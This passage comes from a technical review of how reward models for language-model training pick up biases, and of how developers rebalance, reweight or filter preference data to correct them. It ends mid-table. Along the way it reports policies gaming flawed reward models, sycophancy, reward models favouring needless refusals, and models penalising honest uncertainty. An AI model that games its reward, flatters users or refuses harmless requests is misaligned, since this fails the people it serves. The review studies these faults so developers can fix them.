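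Filtering on this ratio could also remove discerning raters along with careless ones. Prompts about self-harm range from worried questions to requests for methods, and someone who scores them very differently may be paying closer attention than someone who gives them all 90. The filter clearly favours stricter raters. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so making the rater pool match the census would not fix the problem.

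Direct repeats are a cleaner test, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would add only $250. But repeats can't detect differences between raters who each interpret a word such as "helpful" consistently. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Errors that a representative sample repeats

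Random answers weaken a reward model's training signal but don't usually reverse it. Suppose 30% of raters have no preference between a short answer and a long one, and 60% of the rest prefer the short one. If the raters without a preference choose at random, the short answer is still chosen in 57% of comparisons. If they pick the long answer 80% of the time because it looks more thorough, the short answer is chosen in only 48%, and the reward model learns to score the long one higher. A representative sample would produce the same result if the same share of the population had no preference. Recruiting such a sample removes the error of asking the wrong people, but it doesn't remove answers that people make up on the spot or errors that raters share, such as the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains.

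PRISM contains signs of such shared tastes. Although its participants were a varied group, on average they gave higher scores to longer answers and numbered lists, and lower scores to refusals. These and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and with a 50-word limit, longer answers may simply have been more useful.

Working conditions could be another source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing raters' mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions while they work. They suggest that people under sustained stress, for instance from reading many prompts about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

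Suppose stress affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer on those labels. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. At an optimisation pressure of 10, tuning multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not change the average shift. Raters who share conditions would also provide less information than their number suggests. For example, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

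These numbers are illustrative, and as of the version dated 30 September 2026, the proposal had not been tested on data. It describes a pilot that would measure comforting language in answers from three versions of Tülu 3 to 200 prompts. The pilot would check whether the measures work, but could not show that raters' stress caused anything. A direct test would follow individual raters to see whether their choices drift as they read more distressing material, which requires records that companies keep private. The evidence of strain also comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, with much less from people who rank answers.

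### What raters are for

A developer also has to decide what raters should contribute. Coyne distinguishes three accounts. On the *extension* account, raters apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. On the *evidence* account, they supply information the designers lack, about facts or a community's views. On the *authority* account, they represent the people affected and have some right to decide, even where the designers disagree.

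Coyne argues that complaints about representation are misplaced if raters are extending the designers' judgement. Under that view of raters, InstructGPT's selection tests make sense, and one would expect the pool to resemble the designers. Critics can object that the designers' preferences are the wrong target, but a census-matched pool would not change the target if it were then trained to agree with the designers.

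If raters supply evidence, the right mix of raters depends on the question. Questions of fact, such as the correct dose of a medication, need knowledgeable raters. A diverse pool can still help with factual questions about harm, because people in a particular situation may notice dangers that outsiders miss, but it doesn't need to include each group in proportion to its size. Proportions matter when the question is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. A representative sample then works like an opinion poll, and disagreement among raters is part of the result.

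On the authority account, representation gives the raters a right to decide, so it would matter even if a few company employees would have chosen the same answers. Coyne adds that designers probably also have to agree to be bound by the result. A census-matched group of paid participants therefore doesn't acquire authority just by filling in ratings. Kirk and colleagues themselves call this kind of participation "thin", because the people who provide feedback rarely share in the benefits.

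The three accounts also lead to different treatment of inconsistent raters. A company that uses raters to extend its own judgement can drop the inconsistent ones. A researcher collecting evidence can give them less weight, provided the measure of inconsistency is sound. If raters are there to exercise authority, dropping them looks more like taking votes away from people who haven't thought hard about the ballot. In PluriHarms, it would also have shifted the outcome towards stricter judgements.

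Coyne finds that real projects mix these accounts, often without saying so. OpenAI selected labellers for agreement with its researchers, but also asked them how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which treats them as a source of independent knowledge. In its instructions, OpenAI asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard applied. Coyne suggests that such ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree.

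Coyne proposes collecting feedback separately for different kinds of question. The company might decide on tone, knowledgeable people might check facts, and a representative body might decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. This costs more than using one pool for everything. If the results are combined into a single score, somebody must also decide how much each one counts. Coyne notes that this decision too could rest on the designers' judgement, on evidence or on representative authority.

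## Retraining experiments: balancing the content of the comparisons

A developer can also keep the same raters and balance the content of the pairs. Researchers have tried this by deleting pairs, writing new ones and recombining answers from old ones. Most of their experiments target surface bias, and several don't tune a policy against the reward model.

### Balancing by length

An early test, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), trained reward models on three datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, now several generations old. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

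To balance a dataset, the researchers grouped its pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if there were more pairs with a chosen answer 20 tokens longer than pairs with one 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the two were the same size. They also tried *random pairing*, which adds new pairs by matching a rejected answer with the chosen answer to a different prompt. In these pairs, they labelled the originally rejected answer as better, since it was the one on topic.

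| Dataset and training data | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Policy's average answer (tokens) | Policy's win rate against the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, ordinary | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| WebGPT, length-balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | – | – |
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack, ordinary | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Stack, length-balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
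| Stack, random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD, ordinary | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| RLCD, length-balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. Lost data is probably not the main reason, since the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of the pairs, and dropping as little as 11% of the pairs can correct that imbalance. The ordinary reward model seems to have learned little besides length. It gave similar scores to the two answers in most training pairs, and when it did make a confident prediction, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. Balancing removed this easy signal without adding a better one. The test pairs presumably had the same imbalance as the training pairs, so ignoring length would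 in itself make a reward model somewhat less accurate.

On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, although length no longer predicted the label. Longer replies may differ in other ways, for instance by containing more detail. A reward model that rewards detail will then give longer replies higher scores.

The reward models' accuracy did not predict how well the policies performed. On Stack, the balanced reward model was 8 points less accurate than the ordinary one but produced a better policy, as judged by language models simulating human preferences. The policy's answers were also shorter than before tuning (148 tokens, down from 203), so a bias toward length in these judges can't explain the win. On RLCD, random pairing kept accuracy at 80% and weakened the correlation with length, yet the resulting policy wrote longer answers and lost more often. Singhal and colleagues report no policy result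 for the balanced WebGPT data.

Length balancing is still in use. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines it with a length penalty in the reward model's loss.

### Counterfactual pairs

Deletion works only with the pairs a developer already has. A *counterfactual pair* is a new pair built to separate a feature from the things that usually come with it. A language model rewrites an answer to add only the unwanted feature, and the developer labels the rewrite as worse.

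Bharadwaj and colleagues started with Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Suppose a rater comparing answers to the question about the health benefits of regular exercise chose "Regular exercise lowers the risk of heart disease, improves sleep and lifts mood" over "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." To make a pair that discourages jargon, GPT-4o rewrites the second answer in jargon. The paper's example of such a rewrite begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation" and adds that it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". In the new pair, the first answer is still labeled as chosen, and the jargon version replaces the second as the rejected answer. The rater never saw the jargon version, but the label still holds as long as the rewrite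 did not improve the answer.

The researchers fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature. They measured *skew*, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the version with the feature higher, and *miscalibration*, the share in which the reward model disagreed with the human majority. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% confidence interval) |
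|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the improvement was clear only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models favoured the longer version much less often, but they didn't agree with people much more. If every changed choice went against the longer version, about 9 points of the 15-point drop were corrections and 6 were new mistakes. For lists, the same calculation gives about 3 points of corrections and 7 of new mistakes.

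Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had not favoured lists or sycophantic answers more often than people did. Favouring sycophantic answers less often than people do could still be welcome where the user is wrong, but the sycophancy test used opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, and many of those have no correct answer.

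These pairs are also not strictly balanced, because the feature is always in the rejected response. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the fine-tuning data contained only such pairs. The loss would therefore keep falling as the reward model lowered its score for the feature, so the result depends on how many pairs the developer uses and how long training lasts. A developer needs human judgements of similar pairs to know when to stop.

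One round of training can address several features at once. After training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preference for the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%. Performance on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average.

A free rewrite may change more than the developer intended. *DynaCF* (2026) uses simple substitution rules instead. For mathematics and code, it keeps only counterfactuals that preserve elements such as numbers. Another method, Crome, uses counterfactual pairs to teach the reward model to tell real improvements from changes of style. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that methods of this kind typically lack rigorous guarantees.

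### Prefix bias

When the unwanted feature is a fixed phrase, a developer can balance it almost exactly. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied statements of group identity, such as "I am a woman," in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They define *prefix bias* as a systematic shift in a reward model's preferences when such a statement comes first. In their tests, they put the statement at the start of the answer, not of the user's question.

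Their reward models read two answers together and indicate which is better. Let *M* be 1 if the model picks the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be two prefixes. The first measure, *auto-influence*, gives both prefixes to the same answer *a*:

$$\omega=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q,a}M(q,\;p_1+a,\;p_2+a)-0.5.$$

An unbiased model scores zero. The second measure, *cross-influence*, is how far accuracy moves from its level without prefixes when one prefix is added to the better answer and the other to the worse one.

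A reward model trained on comments from Reddit's legal advice forum preferred a comment with "I am a woman." added to the start over the same comment without it 98.8% of the time. The model's accuracy, normally 79%, fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse comment had this prefix. Much of this effect is not about gender, because "I am a man." also beat no prefix 93% of the time. Comparing two identities is a cleaner test. In these comparisons, "I am a woman." beat "I am a man." 90% of the time, and "I am black." beat "I am white." 79% of the time.

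Kumar and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the preference data. Before training, each base model had its own pattern of preferences among the prefixes. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models all had similar patterns. Christian and colleagues found the opposite for words about freedom and love, where the base model's influence persisted. The results may differ because Reddit comments often include first-person statements, so the labels provide plenty of information about them, whereas few preference pairs concern freedom and love.

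To correct the bias, the researchers made three copies of every training pair and kept the original label, but added a randomly chosen prefix to each answer so that the prefixes could not predict which answer won. After this training, prefixes affected accuracy much less, preferences between identities were close to zero, and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did. The reward models still favoured answers without any prefix, but this does little harm because a chatbot rarely has reason to begin by claiming an identity.

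Keeping the label assumes that identity never changes which answer is better, which can be false when the user's identity is part of the question, as it may be in medicine. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) deals with prompts directly, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information. Each pair is labelled by whether that information affects what a correct response requires. The method equalises the expected reward across matched prompts during policy tuning, and it made policies respond more consistently without lowering answer quality. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' repair, it does not change the reward model's training data.

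### How few biased pairs are enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately put format biases into a reward model. They deleted every pair containing bold text or lists from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, a public dataset with GPT-4 labels. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had one of these formats and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested the reward model on 200 other pairs that differed only in format.

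| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Formatted version wins: bold | Formatted version wins: lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The filtered dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so about a hundred biased pairs were enough to move the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Cleaning a dataset thoroughly enough to prevent this shift is therefore difficult. If 5% of the pairs introduce a format bias and a filter removes 85% of them, 0.75% remain, which is a larger share than Zhang and colleagues needed to produce the shift.

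Their experiment is an extreme case, though, because the added pairs were the only evidence about lists in the dataset. A hundred pairs in which lists always win would matter far less alongside thousands in which lists win and lose equally often. This suggests that trying to delete every pair with a feature leaves a reward model more vulnerable to the few that are missed, and that a developer would do better to keep the pairs and balance them.

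Removing all pairs with bold text or lists also discarded 57% of the data, and the reward model's score on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4. Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping the data and training the reward model to separate quality from format. With this method, the formatted version won 50.5% of the bold pairs and 53% of the list pairs, down from 89% and 92.5%, and the score on difficult chat comparisons rose slightly to 72.8.

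They also tuned policies against the reward model trained on the fully filtered data. Although this reward model was nearly neutral about lists, the tuned policy used both lists and bold text more often than the starting model, which already used them a lot. The reward model also still slightly preferred bold text. Policies that kept generating new answers for the reward model to score picked up planted biases faster than a policy tuned on a single batch.

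### Borrowing answers from other prompts

All of these repairs except random pairing require the developer to name the unwanted feature. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea behind random pairing to a dataset of 700,000 pairs. It paired each answer with answers to other prompts and labelled the on-topic one as better. If both answers belonged to other prompts, it labelled the pair a tie.

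Suppose lists appear in 60% of winning answers and 40% of losing ones. The new pairs use winners and losers equally, both as on-topic answers and as borrowed ones. In these pairs, lists therefore appear in half of the answers on each side and don't predict which side wins. The same is true of any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including features no one has noticed. The original pairs are still unbalanced, so the method reduces a bias without eliminating it.

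The researchers sampled half of the possible new pairs and kept those that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, which gave them 2.4 million pairs in total. The new reward model averaged 84.2% on RewardBench, up from 80.6%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons, where the score rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while the reasoning score fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Liu and colleagues also tested policies. The table gives each policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 and its average answer length in characters. The policy in the last row was trained with direct preference optimisation on its own answers, which the reward model had ranked.

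| Policy | Ordinary reward model | Robust reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9%, 3,072 characters | 47.7%, 1,770 characters |
| Best of 64 | 40.5%, 2,992 characters | 62.8%, 1,770 characters |
| Tuned | 33.5%, 2,416 characters | 52.5%, 1,723 characters |

Increasing the number of draws from 8 to 64 added about 4 points with the ordinary reward model and 15 with the robust one, so the robust model's scores remained useful under stronger selection. A policy tuned with ODIN, a method that targets only length, wrote even shorter answers but won less often (48.3%).

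In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers before training. They then added the same phrase at random to answers sampled from a policy and used each reward model for best-of-N selection. The robust reward model selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did.

The method can do little to reduce agreement bias, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. An answer taken from another conversation usually neither endorses nor corrects the user's claim. It loses the comparison because it is off-topic, even when the other answer endorses a falsehood.

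### Searching for the feature first

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to find the features automatically and then build comparison pairs to counteract them. They train a language model to compare a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and suggest what the reward model is rewarding, such as "uses more formal language". A second model tests each suggestion by adding the feature to the low-scoring answer and removing it from the high-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the low-scoring answer's score rises and the high-scoring answer's score falls. The first model learns from these tests, but even in the best setting fewer than half of its suggestions passed both.

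From 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model, the researchers identified six suspect features:

- padding
- polished language
- repeating the user's own details
- going beyond the question
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

They then built corrective pairs much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had, by adding one of these features to the rejected answer.

He and colleagues also retrained each reward model on the same number of ordinary pairs, a control that Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison lacked. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks mislead reward models, the Mistral-based model's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7 with corrective pairs, but ordinary pairs alone raised it to 76.2. Across the three reward models tested, ordinary pairs produced 60 to 70% of the gain on this benchmark. Corrective pairs made more difference on a second bias benchmark,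 where a Llama-based model went from 62.6 to 65.1 with ordinary pairs and to 70.4 with corrective ones. The third model, from the more recent Skywork series, gained only about a point on either benchmark. Retraining changed the models' general ability little.

This method still requires deciding which features are faults, and language models did much of that filtering. The last item on the list shows why the decision is difficult. In the paper's example, a confidence of "roughly 80–90%" is added to an answer although nothing in the prompt supports it, so a reward model should not reward it. But Fein and colleagues found that leading reward models already penalise honest doubt. When they added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on pairs in which statements of uncertainty always lose could increase that penalty.

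### When length is a merit

Length raises the same difficulty, since an answer may be longer because it contains something useful. Fein and colleagues therefore tested whether wordiness alone can make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, rather than whether the model is neutral about length in general. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordy version of the same correct answer. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171.

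An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when that answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for long answers, picked the correct answer more often when it was concise, and sometimes scored a wrong concise answer above a correct wordy one. Balancing had given them the opposite bias, which a test only for a preference for long answers would have missed.

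### From the reward model to the policy

Even a well-aimed correction can push a policy towards another fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Llama model against a leading reward model while subtracting a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the policy got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. This experiment changed the reward directly rather than the preference pairs, but the same thing can happen after retraining.

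Suppose a base model's answers are 30% short and confident, 10% short and hedged, 20% long and confident, and 40% long and hedged, so half are confident. The reward model adds 0.2 for length and 0.1 for confidence, and the optimisation pressure is 5. The ideal policy is then confident 54% of the time. If the developer balances the data perfectly on length, the reward for length disappears and the reward for confidence stays at 0.1. The ideal policy is now confident 62% of the time, because the base model's short answers were more likely to be confident and they no longer score lower for being short.

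Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish such a substitution from a real repair, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because tuning changes which answers the policy produces, and a fixed test set does not reflect that change. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed was reported with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

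This limits what several of the retraining results can show. Bharadwaj and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and He and colleagues tested only reward models. Singhal and colleagues tuned policies after length balancing on two of their three datasets and got opposite results. Zhang and colleagues tuned policies against reward models trained on filtered or deliberately biased data, and even the filtered data led to more lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues have the strongest evidence that rebalanced content can improve a policy, but their main results cover answer quality and length, not confidence or sycophancy.

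Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two different starting policies, using best-of-N or full tuning, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Best-of-N takes fairly little compute because a developer can generate the answers once and score them with both the original and retrained reward models.

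## Retraining experiments: reweighting and filtering existing comparisons

A developer may already have enough comparisons to correct a bias by making some count more than others. Reweighting avoids the work of writing new pairs of answers, and it needs no new raters. The weights can depend on the features of the answers or on who rated them, and a developer who finds another bias can compute new weights. The main worry is that a large network may learn much the same thing whatever the weights are.

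### Why weights can lose their effect

In the example with 655 winning lists and 345 losing ones, weights work because the reward model must use one score gap for all the lists. A large network that memorises the wording of each pair can instead score the list higher in the 655 pairs and lower in the other 345, so the weights have little effect.

The worry goes back to *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by Byrd and Lipton (2018). Once a network ranks a pair correctly by a wide score gap *m*, the loss on that pair is close to *e*^(−*m*). Multiplying it by a weight *w* gives

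$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)},$$

so the weight has the same effect as narrowing the gap by log *w*. For a weight of 4, that is 1.39. This matters a lot when gaps are around 1 or 2. But if the network can rank every pair correctly, further training keeps widening the gaps, and 1.39 makes little difference to a gap of 20.

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class over the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the two had no clear relationship. Removing some of the cat or dog images from the training data had a lasting effect, and weights could not undo the resulting imbalance. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached similar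 conclusions, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A developer with plenty of data may therefore be safer deleting 310 of the winning lists than giving the losing ones a weight of 1.9.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training a reward model with the same weights for longer and longer. One reason to expect the weights to keep much of their effect is that developers typically train reward models for only one or two epochs. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, found that reward models memorise so heavily that their performance collapses in a second epoch. By comparison, when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle.

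*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) works out what the first step of training does in a simple case where all answers start with equal scores. After one step of size α, the scores of answers *a* and *b* differ by

$$r(a)-r(b)=\alpha\big[(\text{wins}_a-\text{losses}_a)-(\text{wins}_b-\text{losses}_b)\big].$$

If each comparison has a weight, the wins and losses become weighted totals, so the weights have their full effect from the start.

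The other reason is that reward models don't always fit every pair. The small model that Revel and colleagues studied still disagreed with 26% of the human choices in its own training data. As long as a model gets some pairs wrong, weights can influence which ones.

### RM-Bench's three splits

RM-Bench is a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones when style gets in the way. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct answer and an incorrect one, both in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits:

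- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate answer would get every Easy comparison right and every Hard one wrong, while a model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three splits. Removing a style bias should therefore raise accuracy on Hard and lower it on Easy, so a fall on Easy is not in itself a sign of damage. A fall on Normal is more worrying, because removing a style bias can't explain it.

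### Patterning: from a target to a set of weights

*Patterning* is a method for choosing which pairs to reweight, given a description of how the reward model should change. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs. It was right on 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

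They then used a noisy version of gradient descent to sample 400 slightly different versions of this model, all close to the original. For each version, they measured the loss on the training pairs and on each RM-Bench split. From these measurements they estimated the *susceptibility* of each split's loss φ to each training pair *j*:

$$\chi_j(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big].$$

Here ℓ*ⱼ* is the loss on pair *j* and *L* is the average training loss. If the versions that do unusually well on pair *j* also tend to do well on Hard, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

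Next, the developer solves for weights that move the losses in a chosen direction. Suppose there are four training pairs, and they want to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1.

| Training pair | Effect of more weight on Easy loss | Effect of more weight on Hard loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer won | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Shorter answer won | +1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Correct answer won | −1 | −1 | 1 |
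| Incorrect answer won | +1 | +1 | 1 |

Other weights would also reach the target, but these differ least from 1. Patterning corrects only the bias that the target describes. The mislabelled pair keeps its full weight because changing it would move both losses in the same direction.

The general formula for the weights is

$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,\big(\chi^{+}\,d\mu\big)_j,$$

where *dμ* is the list of desired changes, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities (it finds the smallest solution), and α sets the strength. After trying several settings, the researchers chose a target of +2 for the Easy loss, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. They then trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

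About 5% of the weights came out negative. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight without its minus sign. The method therefore reverses the raters' choices on nearly 4,000 comparisons and changes how much the others count. The theory holds only for small changes, and these are much larger, so it can suggest which way to change the weights, but retraining is needed to show whether the changes work.

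### What patterning changed

The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs. The last column shows accuracy for a second target, which sets separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt, for a total of 15 losses.

| Test | Ordinary weights | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
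| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, while the overall score barely moved. The reward model became less biased but no better at judging content. On chat prompts, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, closing the gap, but on code it hardly changed.

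This is indirect evidence that weights can matter in a reward model. The researchers trained for one epoch, and Byrd and Lipton would also expect weights to have an effect that early in training. However, the swapped labels may account for some of the change, and the experiment does not show whether the change would persist with longer training.

One set of safety prompts in RM-Bench contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question, and the incorrect one refuses. On these prompts, the three-loss target made the reward model much more likely to favour a needless refusal, lowering Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% and Normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4%.

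Full answers are usually longer than refusals, so Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs in which a refusal had lost to an answer more than twice as long. They found 2,112, nearly all from one of Skywork's source datasets. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole collection, and 27% of them had negative weights. Swapping the labels on these pairs trained the reward model to score the refusal higher.

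The researchers then trained again with the weights of these 2,112 pairs set to 1. Easy accuracy on these prompts ended up 13 points below its original level instead of 44, which removed about two-thirds of the drop, and the overall gain on Hard was just as large. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, a developer can trace a side effect to its source and test the explanation. But someone has to notice the side effect first, and this one showed up because RM-Bench happens to cover needless refusals.

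The fifteen-loss target largely avoided the problem, lowering Easy accuracy by less than 2 points. It also changed the data more, swapping the labels on 18% of pairs. It gave less weight to one large group of pairs that looked useful, because they improved Easy accuracy more than Hard accuracy.

RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so we should expect some improvement on it. RewardBench 2 is a better check because its prompts and answers come from neither RM-Bench nor the training data, though it isn't fully independent, since the researchers consulted it when they chose their settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with the three-loss target and 4.3 points with the fifteen-loss target, so the finer target did more harm there even though it looked better on RM-Bench overall.

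They also tested whether a simpler rule would do as well, weighting pairs only by the difference in length between the two answers, at a strength matched to patterning's weights. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. The researchers acknowledge that a gentler version might have done better.

**Transfer to other models.** Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, so it matters whether developers can reuse the weights for other models. The weights from the three-loss target raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights seem to depend partly on the base model's family, even though the preference pairs are the same.

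Wang and colleagues did not tune a policy against the new reward models. As a next step, they suggest measuring losses on the policy itself, which would make the weights target the behaviour developers care about.

### Filtering 40 million pairs

The effect of a filter depends on how it chooses which pairs to drop. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs by the difference in reward between their two answers, which produced more accurate reward models and better RLHF results on three open models. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learns weights during training to deal with noisy labels. Both methods target unreliable data rather than a particular bias, so they may not correct a reward model that is consistently biased.

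Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user's false belief over a correction 60% of the time, and a developer keeps only the pairs on which an automated judge makes the same choice as the rater. If the judge picks the agreeing answer 70% of the time, independently of the rater, the filter keeps the 42% of pairs where both chose the agreeing answer and the 12% where both chose the correction. The agreeing answer now wins 78% of the remaining comparisons, and the reward gap rises from 0.41 to 1.25. If the judge instead picks the correction 70% of the time, the agreeing answer wins only 39%. This kind of filter therefore strengthens a bias that the judge shares with the raters, though it can remove one that the judge lacks.

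In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the largest open example of such a filter. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. The human judgements came from fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers. Together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, so they probably checked around 100,000 pairs.

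The annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model, found human-checked pairs that it got wrong, and searched the unchecked data for similar ones. Several language models then labelled these pairs, with human-labelled examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this process covered about a million pairs.

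The researchers filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. They used two reward models, one trained only on human-checked pairs and the other the best model from the earlier rounds. In the stricter of their two filters, they kept a pair if its original label matched the first model's choice and also matched the choice of either the second model or the language-model judges. When people later checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept.

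The resulting reward models improved on all three RM-Bench splits. The Llama 3.1 8B version scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard, compared with 70.5%, 74.2% and 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. The 21-point gain on Normal means the new model is much better at judging content, an improvement that patterning did not achieve. With Gemma 2 9B, the base model that Wang and colleagues used, the filtered data gave an overall score of 86.1%, compared with 66% to 69% after patterning. This took about 350 times as many pairs as the Skywork set used for patterning, and many new judgements.

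The amount of data alone does not explain the improvement, since adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an early version of the project brought almost no gain. The researchers also compared the average benchmark scores of reward models trained on different versions of the data after eight rounds.

| Treatment of the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 |
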